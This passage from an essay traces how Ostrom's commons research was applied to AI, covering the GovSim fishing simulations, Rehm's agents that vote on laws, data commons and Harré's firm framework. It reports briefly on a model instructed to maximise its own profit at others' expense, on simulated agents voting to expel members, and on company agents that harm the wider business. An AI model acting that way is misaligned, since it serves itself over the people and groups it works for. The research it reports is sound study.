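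Jesse Clifton showed a similar preference in an agenda for the Effective Altruism Foundation. Clifton asked what we can learn from history about when rivals succeed in auditing each other, a question close to Ostrom's about monitoring. Clifton's example was the Treaty on Open Skies, under which countries let each other fly over their territory to observe military activity.

### Language models that share a lake

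By 2024, researchers could run a commons experiment with language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. Unlike the agents in the orchard, these models could talk to each other in ordinary English. In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) called their simulation the Governance of the Commons Simulation, or GovSim, a name that recalls the title of Ostrom's book. They wanted to know whether language models could develop rules from the bottom up, as people do when they manage a shared resource.

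In one version, five copies of the same model fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tons. Each copy privately chooses its catch for the month. The simulation then reveals all the catches, and the copies can discuss them. The remaining fish double by the next month, up to 100 tons. If less than five tons are left, the fishery collapses.

A full lake holds 100 tons of fish. Five fishers can each take ten tons a month, because the remaining 50 tons grow back to 100. If each takes 12 instead, the lake falls to 40 tons and recovers to 80, then falls to 20 and recovers to 40. In the third month the fishers want 60 tons but only 40 are left, so the fishery collapses.

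Piatti and colleagues also wrote versions about sheep on a pasture and factories on a river, with the same underlying mathematics. They ran each model five times in each version and counted the runs in which the resource lasted for 12 months:

| Model | Runs that lasted 12 months |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8 of 15 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 7 of 15 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 6 of 15 |
| Qwen-110B | 3 of 15 |
| GPT-4 | 1 of 15 |
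| Eight other models | 0 of 15 each |

Many of the weaker models ruined the resource in the first month. The researchers thought most of them failed because they couldn't work out the long-term effects of what they took.

To test this, they gave the models a hint based on the moral question "What if everybody did that?" According to *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025), a later study of the same simulation, the hint told each model how much the group could safely take and that the resource would shrink if everyone took more than that. Piatti and colleagues found that resources lasted significantly longer with the hint.

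In Ostrom's laboratory, by contrast, people who learned the best joint strategy soon went back to taking too much. They understood the game but were tempted to break the rule. The weaker language models may not have understood the game, so their failures are weak evidence about temptation.

Communication helped in both cases. In the simulation, it reduced overuse by 21 per cent, and about 62 per cent of the models' dialogue was negotiation. But the simulation is weak independent support for Ostrom's findings, because language models are trained on enormous amounts of human writing, which probably includes many accounts of the tragedy of the commons and how to avoid it.

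Piatti and colleagues also tested how well a group coped with an outsider. They let four copies of GPT-4o fish together for three months, then added a fifth instructed to maximise its own profit and ignore everybody else's welfare. The number of runs that lasted a full year fell from eight to five. In one successful run, the newcomer took a lot at first, but the others persuaded it to take less. Ostrom's first principle, clear boundaries, would have let the group decide whether to admit the newcomer.

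### Agents that write their own laws

The models in GovSim could make promises but had no way to enforce them. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) let the agents pass laws. Any of the five agents could propose a law as a short computer program, for example to limit catches, fine offenders, share out savings or expel a member. The simulation tested each proposal and showed the agents what it would do. If a majority voted for the law, it applied in every later round.

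This tests something like Ostrom's third principle, that people who live under the rules should help change them. Rehm used eight newer models, though none was among the strongest available in 2026. He also made the task harder. Each agent needed seven tons of fish a round and dropped out for good if it could not get them from its catch or savings.

He ran the experiment on three lakes. The first always had enough fish for everyone. In the second, the supply shrank, and the agents could all survive only if they saved during the good years. The third eventually produced only 28 tons a round when five agents needed 35. The table shows how often a group lasted all 12 rounds without anyone starving, with 40 runs in each cell:

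| Lake | Without laws | With laws |
|---|---|---|
| Enough fish for everyone | 52.5% | 75% |
| Enough only with early saving | 5% | 5% |
| Too few fish | 0% | 2.5% |

Laws seemed to help when there was plenty of fish, but the improvement was no longer statistically significant after Rehm corrected for the chance that one of six such comparisons would look impressive by luck. Laws made no clear difference on the other two lakes.

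The third lake could feed exactly four agents, so one way to prevent starvation was to expel somebody. About 17 per cent of all proposals were laws that would visibly expel a named agent. Fewer than 2 per cent of these laws passed, compared with 35 per cent of limits on catches.

Rehm then varied how a single expulsion law took effect. Support was 8 per cent when the preview named an agent who would have to leave at once, and 55 per cent when the law would expel someone only in a future crisis, so the preview showed no victim. A difference remained even when voters could read the whole program. This is stronger evidence than the votes in the original runs because the rest of the law stayed the same.

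Two changes made a clear difference on the third lake. When Rehm let the agents reason longer, 11 of 40 runs ended without starvation, but in all 11 the group had removed at least one member. When he instead gave the group a reserve of 100 tons, which the agents still had to pass a law to share, 11 of 40 runs again ended without starvation, and all five agents remained in ten of those. Ostrom's principles are about how people share a resource, and no sharing rule can make a lake produce more fish. The reserve made up the shortfall, so the agents hardly ever proposed expelling anyone.

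### From cyberattacks to shared data

Legal scholars separately brought Ostrom's work into AI governance. Scott Shackelford works at Indiana University's Ostrom Workshop, the research centre that Elinor and Vincent Ostrom founded. He first applied polycentric governance to cyberattacks, which no government can prevent alone because companies own so many of the networks. He later extended it to AI.

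In 2020 Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp asked whether the world needs one central body for AI or can manage with many separate ones. They thought a central body could be more efficient and powerful, but that it might be slow and brittle, and that strict rules might make countries reluctant to join. They suggested watching whether the existing mixture of institutions was organising itself or was inadequate. In the 1960s the Ostroms and their colleagues had asked much the same question about American cities.

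Other writers focused on AI's training data. Saffron Huang and Divya Siddarth argued in 2023 that companies train their models on a digital commons of public writing and images, and may damage it. If people stop posting answers on a public forum because a chatbot has already learned them, or if machine-made text makes their work hard to find, everyone, including the companies, has less to draw on. Huang and Siddarth proposed that these companies contribute good data in return and help pay for independent monitoring.

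Garrido-Merchán made the fullest use of Ostrom's eight principles in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He divided the resources behind AI into five layers: data, computing power, models, knowledge (including tests of models), and energy. He then asked which principles an institution applies to each layer, producing a grid of 40 cells.

Many of his examples already exist. In a data trust, people hand control of their data to a trustee who must act in their interests. In a data cooperative, members own the organisation that manages their data, much as members own a credit union. In the BigScience project, researchers from many institutions trained an openly available language model on a public supercomputer.

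Garrido-Merchán defended calling a dataset a common-pool resource, even though anyone can copy it without using it up, with an argument from the book on knowledge that Ostrom edited with Charlotte Hess. People still have to check the data, document it, store it and defend its licence. A project can run out of time and money for this work while thousands of people benefit from the results.

The argument works well for a volunteer project whose maintainers are exhausted, but less well for some of Garrido-Merchán's other examples. Governments pay for the American and European programmes that give researchers access to powerful computers, and a researcher who receives computing time doesn't necessarily have any say in the rules, unlike the fishers at Alanya. These programmes may be very useful, but Garrido-Merchán treats collective decision-making as the defining feature of a commons, so by his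 definition they qualify only to the extent that their users help run them.

He also discussed several problems with the idea. Companies may call a model open while holding back much of what others would need to study or rebuild it. They may take from a commons and give nothing back. A community that governs its data well may still depend on a few firms for the chips needed to use it.

### Ostrom's rules inside a company

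In *From Firms to Computation*, Harré (2025) applied Ostrom's principles to companies that use AI agents. An agent that buys advertising or trades shares may do well by its own measure but harm the rest of the business. Harré wanted rules that would bring the interests of people, AI agents and the company closer together, and used graduated sanctions as his worked example.

His framework comes partly from evolutionary biology. Selection can happen within a group, where selfish members may do best, and between groups, where cooperative groups may do best. He used the Price equation, which splits the overall change into these two parts:

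overall change = selection between groups + average selection within groups

The two can have opposite effects, as an invented example shows. A company has two teams of ten trading agents. In the first team, eight agents share information and two hoard it. In the second, the numbers are reversed. Each agent scores 1 plus the proportion of its team that shares, minus 0.3 if it shares information itself. The company then copies each agent in proportion to its score.

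In the first team, sharers score 1.5 and hoarders 1.8. In the second, they score 0.9 and 1.2. Hoarders do better in both teams, so the proportion of sharers falls from 80 to 77 per cent in the first and from 20 to 16 per cent in the second. But the first team grows more, so the proportion of sharers across the whole company rises from 50 to 51 per cent. If the company takes 0.2 from every hoarder's score, that proportion rises to 55 per cent.

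Harré's approach suits a company because managers can measure what its agents do, change the rules and switch off agents that break them. Competing companies have no manager above them, so penalties are much harder to impose on a rival laboratory than on a trading program.

### Newcomers and earlier authors

Either Dafoe or his co-authors on the 2020 paper could have suggested citing Ostrom. All seven co-authors worked at DeepMind, and two of them, Joel Leibo and Thore Graepel, had also worked on the orchard paper. But the 2020 paper cites two Ostrom articles, and neither is among the ten that the orchard paper cites. One of the two, from 1998, was her presidential address to the American Political Science Association, which a political scientist such as Dafoe could easily have known.

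People who had written about AI competition without Ostrom have since worked with people who had used her research. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) examined what might go wrong when many advanced AI systems interact. Its authors included Clifton and also Gillian Hadfield, who had co-written the OpenAI paper on cooperation between companies. Leibo and two more of Dafoe's co-authors from 2020 also helped write it. This collaboration doesn't show that any of them had changed their minds about Ostrom.

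Most of the people who made substantial use of Ostrom's work came from outside the early AI risk community. They were computer scientists, lawyers and scholars of institutions working on problems that her theory already fitted. Sustrik, who brought her work to LessWrong, is an exception, but his essay was about coordination in general. Dafoe is the clearest case of an early author who began to cite her, and he did so only briefly.

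### Still not an answer to the race

None of these works uses Ostrom's principles mainly to explain how rival developers could stop racing. Pitt, Perolat and Harré studied how agents behave, and Garrido-Merchán studied how people might share the resources behind AI. Shackelford's work on polycentric governance comes closer because it deals with rival companies and states, but it began with the problem of defending networks. Stern adapted Ostrom's principles to risky technologies in 2011 but did not apply them to an AI race.

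This fits the idea that Ostrom's work entered the field mainly as a guide to software agents and shared resources. But a handful of works is too few to establish how often the rest of the field uses her research, and a less prominent paper may have applied her principles to the AI race.

Ostrom's work caught on in subjects where researchers can see who is using a resource and how much of it is left. A simulated lake, for example, has a known number of fish, and a data cooperative has a list of members. Researchers can also try a rule and replace it if it fails, which they can't do with a race between superpowers.

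Sharing AI resources could even make the race worse. A public programme that gives more groups the chips and models they need to build very powerful systems may add competitors, and in the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, more competitors usually meant more danger. This danger is remote for a university laboratory, since most people who use a public computer are far behind the leading developers. It is more serious when developers release a model close to the best in the world for anyone to download, because they can't take it back.

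Shared safety tests, part of Garrido-Merchán's knowledge layer, carry less of this risk. Developers who jointly fund a set of tests and agree on who runs them could check each other's systems without handing over the means to build them. A developer also gives up less by sharing a good safety test, because it is worth much less to a rival than a warehouse full of chips.
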